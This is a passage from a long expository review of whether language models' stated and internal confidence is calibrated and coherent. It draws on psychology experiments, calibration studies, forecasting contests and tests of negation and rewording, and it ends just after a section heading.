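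On one interpretation, confidence that follows accuracy is like an outside observer's knowledge of the model. A model that has learned how often it fails at a certain type of sum can predict its errors on similar sums, but so could anyone with the same record. The same interpretation treats confidence that follows consistency as a first-person form of self-knowledge, because it draws on how concentrated the model's own probabilities are. This signal appeared early in training and transferred to new subjects, as Binder and colleagues' test requires.

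However, they did not test whether a second model could predict the first one's consistency just as well. It might have, because questions that leave one model undecided may leave others undecided too. Even if the models' confidence does reflect self-knowledge, they have learned how committed they are to an answer, which can't help them detect errors they repeat every time.

### How a model produces the confidence it states

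A chatbot's user usually sees only a statement such as "I'm 90% sure", not the model's probabilities or activations. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such statements come from an assessment the model makes only when someone asks for a rating, or from one it forms while answering and retrieves later.

The researchers mainly studied Gemma 3 27B. They gave it trivia questions along with its earlier answers and asked how confident it was. Its ratings were reasonably calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 12 points and an AUC of 0.71. The line break immediately after the answer was the important position. When the researchers replaced the activations there with those from a question on which the model had been unsure, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Activations from a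 question on which it had been confident raised its stated confidence.

They also prevented the model from looking back at certain parts of the text when it gave its rating. Blocking the question and answer made little difference. With a short prompt, blocking the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, roughly twice as many as blocking an irrelevant position. The model therefore seems to have formed and stored an assessment before it reached the request for a rating.

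This assessment is more than a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But the average token probability (AUC 0.75) predicted correctness slightly better than the stated confidence did, so whatever else influenced the ratings didn't make them more accurate overall. The answer was also in the prompt, so another model could have read it and perhaps judged it just as well.

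A model's stated confidence can also leave out information that the model has. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes questions on which stated confidence was close to useless while probes had AUCs of 0.6 to 0.8. The rating scale itself can be a problem. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and three values made up more than 75% of the ratings. A scale from 0 to 20 gave better results.

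A bias towards saying yes can make these reports look better than they are. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, separately, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's reports agreed with its results 91% of the time. But it answered 93% of the questions correctly, so saying yes every time would have done better. To remove this effect, Park and colleagues used a measure from psychology:

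sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

Here the hit rate is how often the model responds yes when its answer is right, and the false alarm rate is how often it responds yes when its answer is wrong. The function z converts each rate into a position on the bell curve. For Gemini, the rates were about 97% and 88%, which gives a sensitivity of only 0.68. A sensitivity of zero would mean its reports contained no information about which answers were right.

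Park and colleagues then trained several small models by making random changes to their parameters and favouring the changes that improved both their answers and their reports. The sensitivity of Qwen2.5 3B rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the 0.95 of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Claude answered far more of the questions correctly.

### Familiarity and the feeling of knowing

People often feel that they know an answer before they have retrieved it. This "feeling of knowing", as psychologists call it, can come from the question alone. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) showed people arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, repeating some of them many times. Participants had less than a second to decide whether to retrieve the answer from memory or calculate it. After enough repetitions of a problem, they sensibly chose to retrieve the answer.

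Reder and Ritter then showed the participants problems with the same numbers but a different operation. The participants had never learned the answers to these problems, yet the more often they had seen the numbers, the more often they chose to retrieve an answer from memory. Their feeling of knowing must have come from the familiar look of the problem, since they had no stored answer to detect.

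Language models have a similar signal. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in models' activations that indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's. Changing the activations along these directions could make a model refuse to answer questions about people it knew, or invent facts about people it didn't. So a model may decline to answer because a name is unfamiliar, without first trying to recall the fact. Ashuach and colleagues likewise found that the names and nouns in a factual question accounted for much of their probes' success.

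Park and colleagues used invented facts to try to rule out familiarity. They taught a small model the answers to half the questions in a set about fictional events, then trained it to report its knowledge of ordinary trivia. Its sensitivity on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had not been trained to report on them. Familiarity with real names can't explain this rise. But the model got 51% of the fictional questions right, which suggests that the test included both halves of the set. If so, the model could have succeeded by recognising the questions it had seen before, much as Reder and Ritter's participants recognised the numbers.

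Recognition of this sort doesn't fit neatly on either side of the original contrast. It is information about the model's own history rather than a judgement of how hard a question is in general, because an outsider couldn't tell which invented questions the model had studied. But it doesn't require access to the answer or any grasp of what the question means.

Once an answer has come to mind, people can use other cues. In an experiment Asher Koriat published in 1993, people memorised strings of letters and later tried to recall them. The more letters they recalled, right or wrong, the surer they were that they would recognise the whole string. Their confidence was fairly accurate, because most of the letters they recalled were right.

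Koriat (2012) developed a broader account in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*. When someone chooses between two answers, considerations such as memories, associations and hunches come to mind. The person picks the answer that most of them support, and is more confident the more consistently the considerations support it.

Suppose people have to say whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia. Each person thinks of seven considerations, each with a 70% chance of favouring Sydney, perhaps because Sydney is larger and more famous. The binomial distribution then gives the following results.

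| Answer | People who choose it | Average share of their considerations that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney (wrong) | 87% | 74% |
| Canberra (right) | 13% | 61% |

If people's confidence follows the share of considerations that support their answer, those who are wrong will be more confident than those who are right when most considerations favour the wrong answer. On a question where 70% of the considerations favour the truth, those who are right will be more confident.

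In Koriat's experiments, confident answers were more likely to be correct on questions that most people got right, but more likely to be wrong on questions that most people got wrong. In both cases, people were more confident in the popular answer. Confidence is usually a good guide to the truth because, on most everyday questions, what comes to mind is mostly right.

In a 2021 experiment by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian on people's judgements of what they see, confidence followed how likely a person was to give the same answer again more closely than it followed whether the answer was right. Yax and colleagues, who cite the experiment, found that the models they trained behaved similarly on unfamiliar subjects, though they measured consistency by the spread of a model's probabilities. In both cases, a system without direct access to the truth seems to use the stability of its own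 answer instead.

The people in these experiments understood the questions. Someone who confidently names Sydney as Australia's capital knows what a capital is and that Australia is a country, but their confidence still depends on how readily that answer comes to mind ahead of others. So if a model's confidence depends on familiarity or consistency, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't understand the question.

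## Why does calibration fail on unfamiliar questions?

In Koriat's experiments, people's confidence was a good guide to the truth on some questions and a bad one on others, so how well calibrated they looked depended on which questions Koriat asked. Any forecaster's calibration likewise depends on the distribution of questions, so an unchanged system can become miscalibrated when the questions change.

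Suppose a quiz contains several kinds of question. Among the answers a system gives with confidence p, the share that are right is

P(correct | p) = Σ P(kind k | p) × P(correct | kind k, p),

where the sum runs over the kinds. New questions can push this away from p by changing how common each kind is, or by changing how often the system is right within a kind.

Suppose a system gives every answer a confidence of 80%, and is right on 90% of questions about capitals and 50% of questions about rivers. If three-quarters of the questions are about capitals and the rest are about rivers, it is right 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80% of the time, so it is calibrated. It is not calibrated on any other mix of the two.

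| Share of questions about capitals | Share correct | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 10 points underconfident |
| 75% | 80% | none |
| 50% | 70% | 10 points overconfident |
| 25% | 60% | 20 points overconfident |
| 0% | 50% | 30 points overconfident |

A system that assigned 90% confidence to its answers about capitals and 50% to its answers about rivers would be calibrated on every row. Multicalibration gives this kind of protection, but that protection fails if success rates change within a topic. If the old questions were about European capitals and the new ones are about capitals in the Pacific, the system might be right 60% of the time instead of 90%, and nobody could predict that drop from its results on European capitals.

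### Tricky questions for people

Psychologists had long found that people were overconfident on general-knowledge quizzes. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) suspected that the choice of questions was responsible. They argued that people who don't know an answer rely on cues. For example, someone asked which of two German cities is larger may pick the one with a team in the top football league. If that cue is right for 80% of pairs and the person is 80% confident, they will be calibrated on pairs drawn at random. But a quiz writer who prefers surprising answers will choose too many pairs for which the cue is wrong. If the cue is wrong for half the pairs in the quiz, the same person will be right 50% of the time but still 80% confident.

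They gave people general-knowledge questions of the usual sort, and also comparisons between German cities drawn at random.

| Questions | Average confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 67% | 53% |
| Random pairs of cities | 71% | 72% |

Fourteen points of overconfidence disappeared, but the city questions were also much easier, and people tend to be more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) tried random sampling with harder questions about pairs of American states. When people judged which state had the higher rate of high-school graduation, they were right about half the time but roughly two-thirds confident. Random sampling can't correct a person's mistaken belief about how well a cue works.

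Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) later reviewed many such experiments in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* and concluded that differences in difficulty could not fully explain why people were better calibrated on representative questions. The choice of questions therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of the classic overconfidence.

### Corrections that don't transfer

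*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested image classifiers on pictures blurred or otherwise corrupted to increasing degrees. Calibration got worse as the corruption increased, for every method tested. A temperature chosen to suit clean pictures worked well on other clean pictures, but much less well on heavily corrupted ones.

Language models have the same difficulty. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, fitted a temperature for each of four post-trained models twice, once with multiple-choice questions like those in the test and once with a general collection of instructions and answers. The table gives the calibration error on the multiple-choice test, in percentage points.

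| Model | No correction | Fitted on similar questions | Fitted on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Tulu, 8B) | 18 | 2 | 25 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Mistral (7B) | 34 | 6 | 27 |

For two of the models, applying the temperature correction from general text made calibration worse than applying no correction. Changing the temperature doesn't change which option a model ranks highest, so Llama's accuracy stayed at 66.8%. The general text also had a different format from the test, which probably made the transfer harder than a change of topic alone would.

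In a second test, Jin and colleagues kept the format fixed, training models on one set of short factual questions and testing them on another. Without any correction, the average error was 8 points. Their method, which trains a model to spread its probability more widely while still fitting the training answers, reduced this to 7. The three other training methods increased it. One of them, label smoothing, left Vicuna with an error of 100 points, which means it assigned full probability to its answers and all of them were wrong.

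In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) studied corrections that don't need answers marked right or wrong. They asked a model each question twice and recorded whether the two answers agreed. They then fitted a rising step function that predicts the rate of agreement from an answer's average token probability, and used that prediction as the model's confidence. The table gives the error measured against correctness, in points, averaged over up to nine reasoning models.

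| Test | Token probability | Corrected on the same dataset | Corrected on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| Question answering | 29 | 9 | 18 |

The correction fitted on one set of maths problems increased the error on the other set. In question answering, the raw probabilities were so overconfident that even a correction fitted on different data improved them. The correction transferred better between languages. When Zollo and colleagues fitted it on maths problems in some languages and tested it in others, the error fell from 14 points to 8.

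Measuring how often a model's samples agree on each new question avoids the need for transfer. With 100 extra samples per question, the error was about 4 points in mathematics and 14 in question answering. It hardly changed in the transfer tests because the method fits nothing to old questions. The method's weakness is that the samples may agree on a wrong answer.

Zollo and colleagues also found that models show a pattern similar to the one in people. Both the models' token probabilities and the confidence percentages they stated had larger calibration errors on tests where the models were less accurate.

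When developers train confidence directly, some of what a model learns can carry over to unfamiliar questions. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics to state their confidence before and after reasoning. The first figure had to match the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeeded, and the second had to match whether this particular answer was right. Their method had a lower calibration error than the others they compared it with on graduate-level science questions and trivia, which were not part of this training. However, Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence followed accuracy less and consistency more as questions moved away from the training material.

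### A hard new exam

Models now get more than 90% on MMLU, the multiple-choice test mentioned earlier. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, present Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions intended to replace such tests. Each model gives an answer and a confidence level. Scale Labs calculates the calibration error by squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaging the squares and taking the square root, so large gaps count for more than in the expected calibration error. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results as of 1 May 2026.

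| Model | Share correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 points |
| Muse Spark | 41% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 points |
| Nova Pro | 4% | 80 points |

A model would get Nova Pro's result if it claimed 84% confidence on every question and got 4% right. Gemini's result would fit a constant confidence of about 97%. Between February and May, the calibration error of OpenAI's best listed model fell from 49 points to 38, while the errors of Google's and Anthropic's best listed models barely changed. Accuracy has risen since. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 55.5%, so its average overconfidence can't exceed 44.5 points, even if it claims to be certain of every answer.

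These errors partly reflect how the organisers chose the questions. They tested submitted questions on the leading models of the time and rejected those the models could answer. Selecting for mistakes makes even a calibrated model look overconfident. The models in the table came later, so their own mistakes didn't determine which questions were included in the exam. But models tend to fail on the same questions, so some of the effect must remain.

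Mistakes in the answer key add to the measured error. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, described in an earlier version of the article, suggested that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. If so, a model that knew every correct answer and was certain of it would appear about 30 points overconfident on those questions. The exam is good evidence that models' stated confidence doesn't fall nearly enough when questions get very hard, but it is a poor measure of how overconfident they are on the questions people usually ask.

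### Questions about the future

Forecasting is the cleanest test of calibration on unfamiliar questions, because a model's training text cannot contain the results of events that happened after training ended. Exam answers are already known, so the training text may include them.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs regular contests between professional forecasters and bots, programs that typically use language models to research a question and give a probability. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last two leads are too small to distinguish from luck. Humans still took the top four individual places in the summer, however. Metaculus reports that in the spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions both groups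 answered, but the bots often won by larger margins.

These scores reward discrimination as well as calibration, so a tie doesn't show that the bots were as well calibrated as the professionals. Even if they were, the language model might not be the reason. Metaculus' *FutureEval* newsletter reports that most winning bots combine several forecasts, adjust the result to improve calibration and cap how extreme it can be.

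To measure calibration, Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and asked for an answer and a probability for each. All the questions were about events that resolved after the models' training data ended.

| Model | Average confidence | Share correct | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 69% | 21% |
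| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 64% | 15% |
| Kimi K2 | 79% | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 65% | 28% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 82% | 66% | 32% |

All five models were overconfident, Claude the least. Nel also gives calibration errors of 12 points for Claude and 40 for GPT-5.2, and concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration. The GPT-5.2 figure is probably an artefact. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a number above 50% on all but one question. If those numbers had referred to "yes", the model would have predicted "yes" almost every time and been right on only about 40% of the questions, the share that resolved "yes". It was right on 65%, so it presumably gave its confidence in whichever answer it chose. The table avoids this problem by using confidence in the chosen answer.

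Claude's Brier score was 0.227, only slightly better than the 0.24 from saying 40% every time. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found a similarly small advantage with more questions. They gave six models questions from another market, Polymarket, with no access to news or prices. On about 1,500 events that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against 0.216 for a constant forecast at the base rate. Three of the four had training data that extended past the start of that period, so they could have seen some outcomes. The fourth, Opus 4.1, had the best score, 0.183. By the decomposition given earlier, its resolution must exceed its calibration error by 0.033, so its forecasts carried some information about the events.

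The choice of topics affected the scores more than the choice of Claude model. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sport, though the first figure comes from only 34 questions. The overall scores of the four Claude models differed by less than 0.01. A test with more geopolitics and less sport could have given Opus 4.1 a much better score.

A forecaster can also do well on future events by copying. Some questions on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, come from prediction markets, and entrants see the market price. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* argued that the best systems had caught up with elite human forecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard with the market price they were given and found that 442 had done worse.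 None had demonstrably beaten it, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises the same worry about copying, though the company sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms, where crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with systematic bias in some important areas. A program that repeated the crowd's number would have most of that calibration without processing the question at all, even on events nobody had seen before. Nel's test and Li and colleagues' test are better evidence about the models themselves because neither gave the models a market price to copy.

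### Would understanding help?

A person who has only noticed that cities with top football teams are usually larger will keep trusting that cue wherever they use it. Someone who knows that it works because large cities have more supporters and more money can see that it might fail in a country where mining companies founded the best clubs. They could lower their confidence before getting any answers wrong. Inferential understanding isn't enough for this, because a system could treat paraphrases and negations correctly without knowing why its cues work.

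Understanding the questions would not reveal how someone had selected them. Gigerenzer and colleagues' participants understood the general-knowledge questions but were still overconfident. Their confidence in individual answers was much too high, although their estimates of how many they had got right in total were close to the truth. They seem to have known that such quizzes are hard without applying that knowledge to individual questions.

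The evidence from machines is indirect. Li and colleagues compared heavily traded markets, which tend to concern prominent events, with quieter ones. The Claude models did at least as well on the heavily traded markets as on the quieter ones for events before 2025, but worse for events after June 2025. Familiarity with a subject helps a model recall past events but may not help it predict future ones. A forecaster that understood this difference would be less confident about future prominent events than about past ones. The scores don't show whether the models failed to make this adjustment, because the later prominent events may have been harder to predict.

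If understanding grows with general ability, more capable models should do better on new questions. Li and colleagues found no significant improvement from newer or more expensive Claude models, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1. These models came out within a few months of one another, though, so the comparison could easily have missed a slow trend. Metaculus's bots improved a great deal over a longer period, but they could look up news, and their makers were also improving the software around the models.

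Zollo and colleagues' transfer tests suggest that richer information may help. Besides correcting token probabilities, they trained a classifier on the model's activations to predict whether the model's answers would agree. On familiar maths problems, both methods had an error of about 5 points. On a different set of maths problems, the error rose to 10 points for the classifier and 14 for the corrected token probabilities. The activations contain more information about the question and answer than one average probability does, but the experiment doesn't show that this extra information concerns why an answer is right.

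In a direct test, an experimenter would give two copies of a model the same record of a cue's successes, but explain to only one of them why the cue works. The experimenter would then describe a new setting where that reason no longer holds and ask both copies for probabilities before showing them any results. If only the informed copy lowered its confidence, and by about the right amount, the explanation would have improved its calibration more than the track record alone could.

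## Do the probabilities survive rewording, negation and pressure?

A question on an unfamiliar subject may require facts that a system never learned. An experimenter can avoid this problem by asking about the same claim in different words, or about its negation. A system with inferential understanding should give paraphrases the same probability. It should also give a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 100%. The experimenter doesn't need to know which claims are true, because these relations hold either way.

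### Calibrated but incoherent

Calibration doesn't guarantee that a system's probabilities fit together like this. Suppose a test contains 50 claims about geography and 50 about medieval history, plus the negation of each. A system gives each plain claim the right probability for its subject, but gives every negated claim 50%.

| Subject | Claims | True | Forecast for the claim | Forecast for its negation | Sum |
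|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 50 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 140% |
| Medieval history | 50 | 5 | 10% | 50% | 60% |

This system is perfectly calibrated. Of the claims it rates at 90%, 45 out of 50 are true, and of those it rates at 10%, 5 out of 50 are true. It rates all 100 negated claims at 50%, and exactly half of them are true, 5 about geography and 45 about history. Yet its forecasts for a claim and its negation never add up to 100%. Checking the negated geography claims separately would reveal the problem, since only 10% of them are true.

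A trader could exploit these forecasts. Suppose the system buys and sells tickets that pay $1 if a statement is true, at prices equal to its forecasts. For each geography claim, the trader sells the system a ticket on the claim for 90 cents and one on its negation for 50 cents. Exactly one of them pays out, so the trader pays out $1 of the $1.40 and keeps 40 cents. For each history claim, the trader buys both tickets for a total of 60 cents and collects $1. The system loses $40 over the 100 claims, whichever of them are true.

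Incoherence also worsens the Brier score, which is 0.09 for the plain claims, 0.25 for the negated ones and 0.17 overall. If the system had forecast each negation by subtracting its forecast for the plain claim from 100%, it would have scored 0.09 on both sets.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a 2009 theorem which implies that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones reduces their total squared error, whatever turns out to be true. For example, if a system gives a geography claim a probability of 90% and its negation 50%, the nearest coherent pair is 70% and 30%.

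| | Squared error of 90% and 50% | Squared error of 70% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |
| The claim is false | 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

The total falls by 0.08 either way, and the same correction to the history claims brings the overall Brier score down to 0.13. But the system is no longer calibrated, because claims it now rates at 70% are true 90% of the time. The correction treats both forecasts as equally unreliable. Coherence alone can't show that the plain forecasts were the good ones, which someone would have to know to do better.

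A forecaster can be coherent but ignorant. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, consider questions where exactly one of three labels applies. A system that assigns probability 1/3 to each label, and 2/3 to each statement that a label does not apply, obeys all the laws of probability but provides no information about any particular question. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, mention a coherent forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

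### Typos, odd word order and translation

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, still separate true statements from false ones when the wording is unusual. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated the statements, rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish.

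They measured separation with a linear probe, a small neural network that reads the same activations, and P(True), the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked about a statement. They trained each probe on the same kind of altered text they tested it on. Poor results therefore can't be explained by training only on unaltered text, which could explain why earlier probes failed on negation.

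They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average log loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the text was as hard for the model to predict as a series of random choices among 20 equally likely tokens.

On simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals, all three methods started with an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC fell as perplexity rose, and Haller and colleagues fitted a line for each method to measure how fast. The slopes were −0.64 for P(True), −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the neural network (−0.43 in another passage of the paper). The neural network's results also varied with the type of question.

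| Source of the statements | Slope |
|---|---|
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | −1.76 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions that need some reasoning) | −0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −0.47 |
| Simple statements | −0.46 |

Larger models were not reliably better. With the neural network, Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest slope (−1.53) and Gemma 3 4B had the shallowest (−0.07). With P(True), larger Llama models did slightly better than smaller ones. Separation fell about as fast on questions that the model had answered correctly in their usual form. It held up well for sociology and marketing but fell sharply for world history, and the familiarity of the original wording didn't explain the difference.

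Translation lowered the AUC considerably even though it didn't raise perplexity, so unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation. Some of the drop may come from mistakes made by the translation program. Similarly, enough typos in a city's name can hide which city the statement is about.

Negation had no effect on the neural network's AUC. This is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because the network was trained on negated statements. It could have learned that when two closely associated words, such as "Paris" and "France", appear in a sentence with "not", the statement is false.

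The experiment measures discrimination, not calibration. A system could stay calibrated while its AUC fell, as long as its probabilities moved towards the base rate. The models are also small by 2026 standards, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

Milder rewording changes confidence scores less. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, compared ten ways of getting a confidence score from 11 models, with known sizes of 7 billion to 123 billion parameters. Most methods gave a similar score to before when they reworded the prompt or when the model worded the same answer differently. But most methods' scores also changed too little when the model gave an answer with a different meaning.

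Xia and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each. One simulated system uses the share of right answers to each question as its confidence in every answer, without reading any of them. It has almost no calibration error, and its AUC is 0.83. Its confidence stays the same when an answer is reworded, but also when a right answer is replaced with a wrong one. Stability under rewording is therefore evidence of inferential understanding only if confidence also changes when the meaning does.

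### A claim and its negation

Li and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs of sentences and 60 summaries of medical research. Each item had exactly one correct label out of three. For a pair of sentences, the first could imply the second ("entailment"), contradict it or leave it open. For each label, the researchers asked separately whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two did.

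They compared two systems. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, returns probabilities instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is an open-weight language model released in August 2026, which they ran without step-by-step reasoning. They got probabilities from Qwen both by reading the probability of "yes" as its next word and by asking it to state a number. The table covers 480 statements, each paired with its negation.

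| System | Average distance of the sum from 100% | Average sum | Both above or both below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6 points | 105% | 7% of pairs |
| Qwen, stated probability | 12 points | 105% | 12% of pairs |
| Qwen, next-word probability | 29 points | 74% | 42% of pairs |

Judged by its next-word probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs. It gave "the label is entailment" an average of 11% and "the label is not entailment" an average of 42%, which add up to 53% instead of 100%. The sums were even lower when the second question named the other two labels instead of using "not", so that word wasn't the main problem.

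Qwen's two kinds of probability erred in opposite directions, so at least some of the incoherence comes from how the researchers obtained the numbers. Jev's errors were smaller, at 6 points, but random variation between repeated answers would account for only about 1 of those points. Some of the 6 points may reflect general sensitivity to wording, because Jev's probabilities for "not this label" and "one of the other two", which mean the same thing here, also differed by 6 points on average.

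Jev's results also show that a coherence test can reveal poor calibration without an answer key. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so their probabilities should average 33%. Jev's averaged 38%, which means it overestimated them overall, whichever labels were right.

Larger contradictions appear when a model gives probabilities for several answers to the same question. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model 1,500 factual questions, 16 times each. After each answer, they asked the model how likely that answer was to be right. At most one of several incompatible answers can be right, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 100%, but they exceeded that by about 500 percentage points on average. The model often gave probabilities of nearly 100% to different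 answers to the same question in separate conversations.

Matta and colleagues also report that on 31% of two-step questions, the model's confidence fell when it was given the answer to the first step. They measured confidence here by agreement among sampled answers. They count such a fall as a violation of logic because, for example, the question of where a film's director was born gets easier once someone names the director. But a coherent person can lose confidence in this way. Someone who wrongly believes that a famous French director made the film may be 90% confident in "France", and may have no idea of the answer after learning that it was really an obscure director. The 31% therefore probably includes many cases of ordinary error rather than incoherence.

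When Matta and colleagues reworded questions, the share of samples that agreed changed by 16 points on average. Some of this change is due to chance. If an answer's true share is 70%, two sets of 16 samples would differ by about 13 points on average, even with identical wording. In another test, they asked a Llama model to reason step by step. Its calibration error fell by 22%, but its sensitivity to rewording hardly changed, so better calibration doesn't always make a model more consistent.

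Base models also have trouble with logical relations. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the words a model treats as plausible are consistent across related sentences. For example, "alcohol" is a sensible way to complete "When driving, it is not safe to drink", but not "When driving, it is safe to drink". The models did poorly on negation, mutually exclusive statements and paraphrases, and larger models did worse on some tests.

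Even the probability of a two-word phrase can depend on how someone calculates it. By the laws of probability,

P(first word) × P(second word | first word) = P(second word) × P(first word | second word).

In *ConTestS*, Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024) asked models to fill in two missing words in either order, and found that the product of the two words' probabilities depended on the order. Among models of the kind behind chatbots, larger models had larger discrepancies. Those models are now old and were not mainly trained to fill gaps.

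### Betting against current models

Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence in 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They showed each model a share's returns over the previous 60 trading days, without naming the company, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about each range and every combination of two or three, which made 14 questions. They asked each question in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't see its other answers.

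They then calculated how much a trader could be sure of winning:

guaranteed profit = the largest value, over all sets of bets b with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of the worst-case result of Σ bᵢ(outcomeᵢ − pᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a negative b is a bet against the event. The total staked can't exceed one unit. In one example, a model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to the return being in one of those two ranges. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 3.34 percentage points lower. The trader bets a third of a unit on each range and a third against the combined range, for a sure profit of about 0.011 units.

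This profit also equals the smallest margin within which every probability can be adjusted to make the whole set coherent. In the example, each of the three has to change by about 1.1 points. By the same measure, the geography forecasts of 90% and 50% have an incoherence of 0.2, because each has to move by 20 points.

The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with an average profit of 0.002. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, with 0.199. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This doesn't show that coherence causes accuracy, since more capable models may be better at both. Some models' training data also extended past the dates in the test, so it may have included some of the outcomes.

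Random variation doesn't explain GPT-OSS's remaining incoherence, because 95% of its answers were the same in all five attempts. Incoherence rose when the questions linked two shares or several days. But when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. This suggests that GPT-OSS can apply the relevant rules when it is given related questions together, but doesn't reliably work out the related answers when it is given only one.

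### Why training on text allows incoherence

Dragonevskiy shows that even a perfect next-word predictor can be incoherent across styles of writing. Suppose half of all writers assert some claim and the other half deny it. Of those who assert it, 70% write formally and 30% casually. Among those who deny it, the proportions are reversed. A model that matches the text exactly gives the claim a probability of 70% in formal writing and 30% in casual writing.

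Both figures are correct predictions of what people write. But a user may choose a formal or casual style for reasons unrelated to the claim. A trader could buy a ticket at 30 cents in one style and sell it at 70 cents in the other. More training text wouldn't remove the gap, because log loss never compares the model's probabilities for the same claim in two settings. Dragonevskiy accepts that it is rational to use style as evidence about the writer. The problem arises when people treat a prediction of text as a judgement of the claim.

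Dragonevskiy trained small models to be more coherent by penalising them for the profit a trader could make from their answers. This cut the guaranteed profit from claims and their negations by about a factor of 100, but in half the runs the model settled on uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded calibration solved this. In a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, incoherence fell almost to zero, but the model also became nearly certain of most of its answers. The method did not correct factual errors, so a model can learn to give consistent probabilities without learning more about the world.

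### Irrelevant remarks and objections

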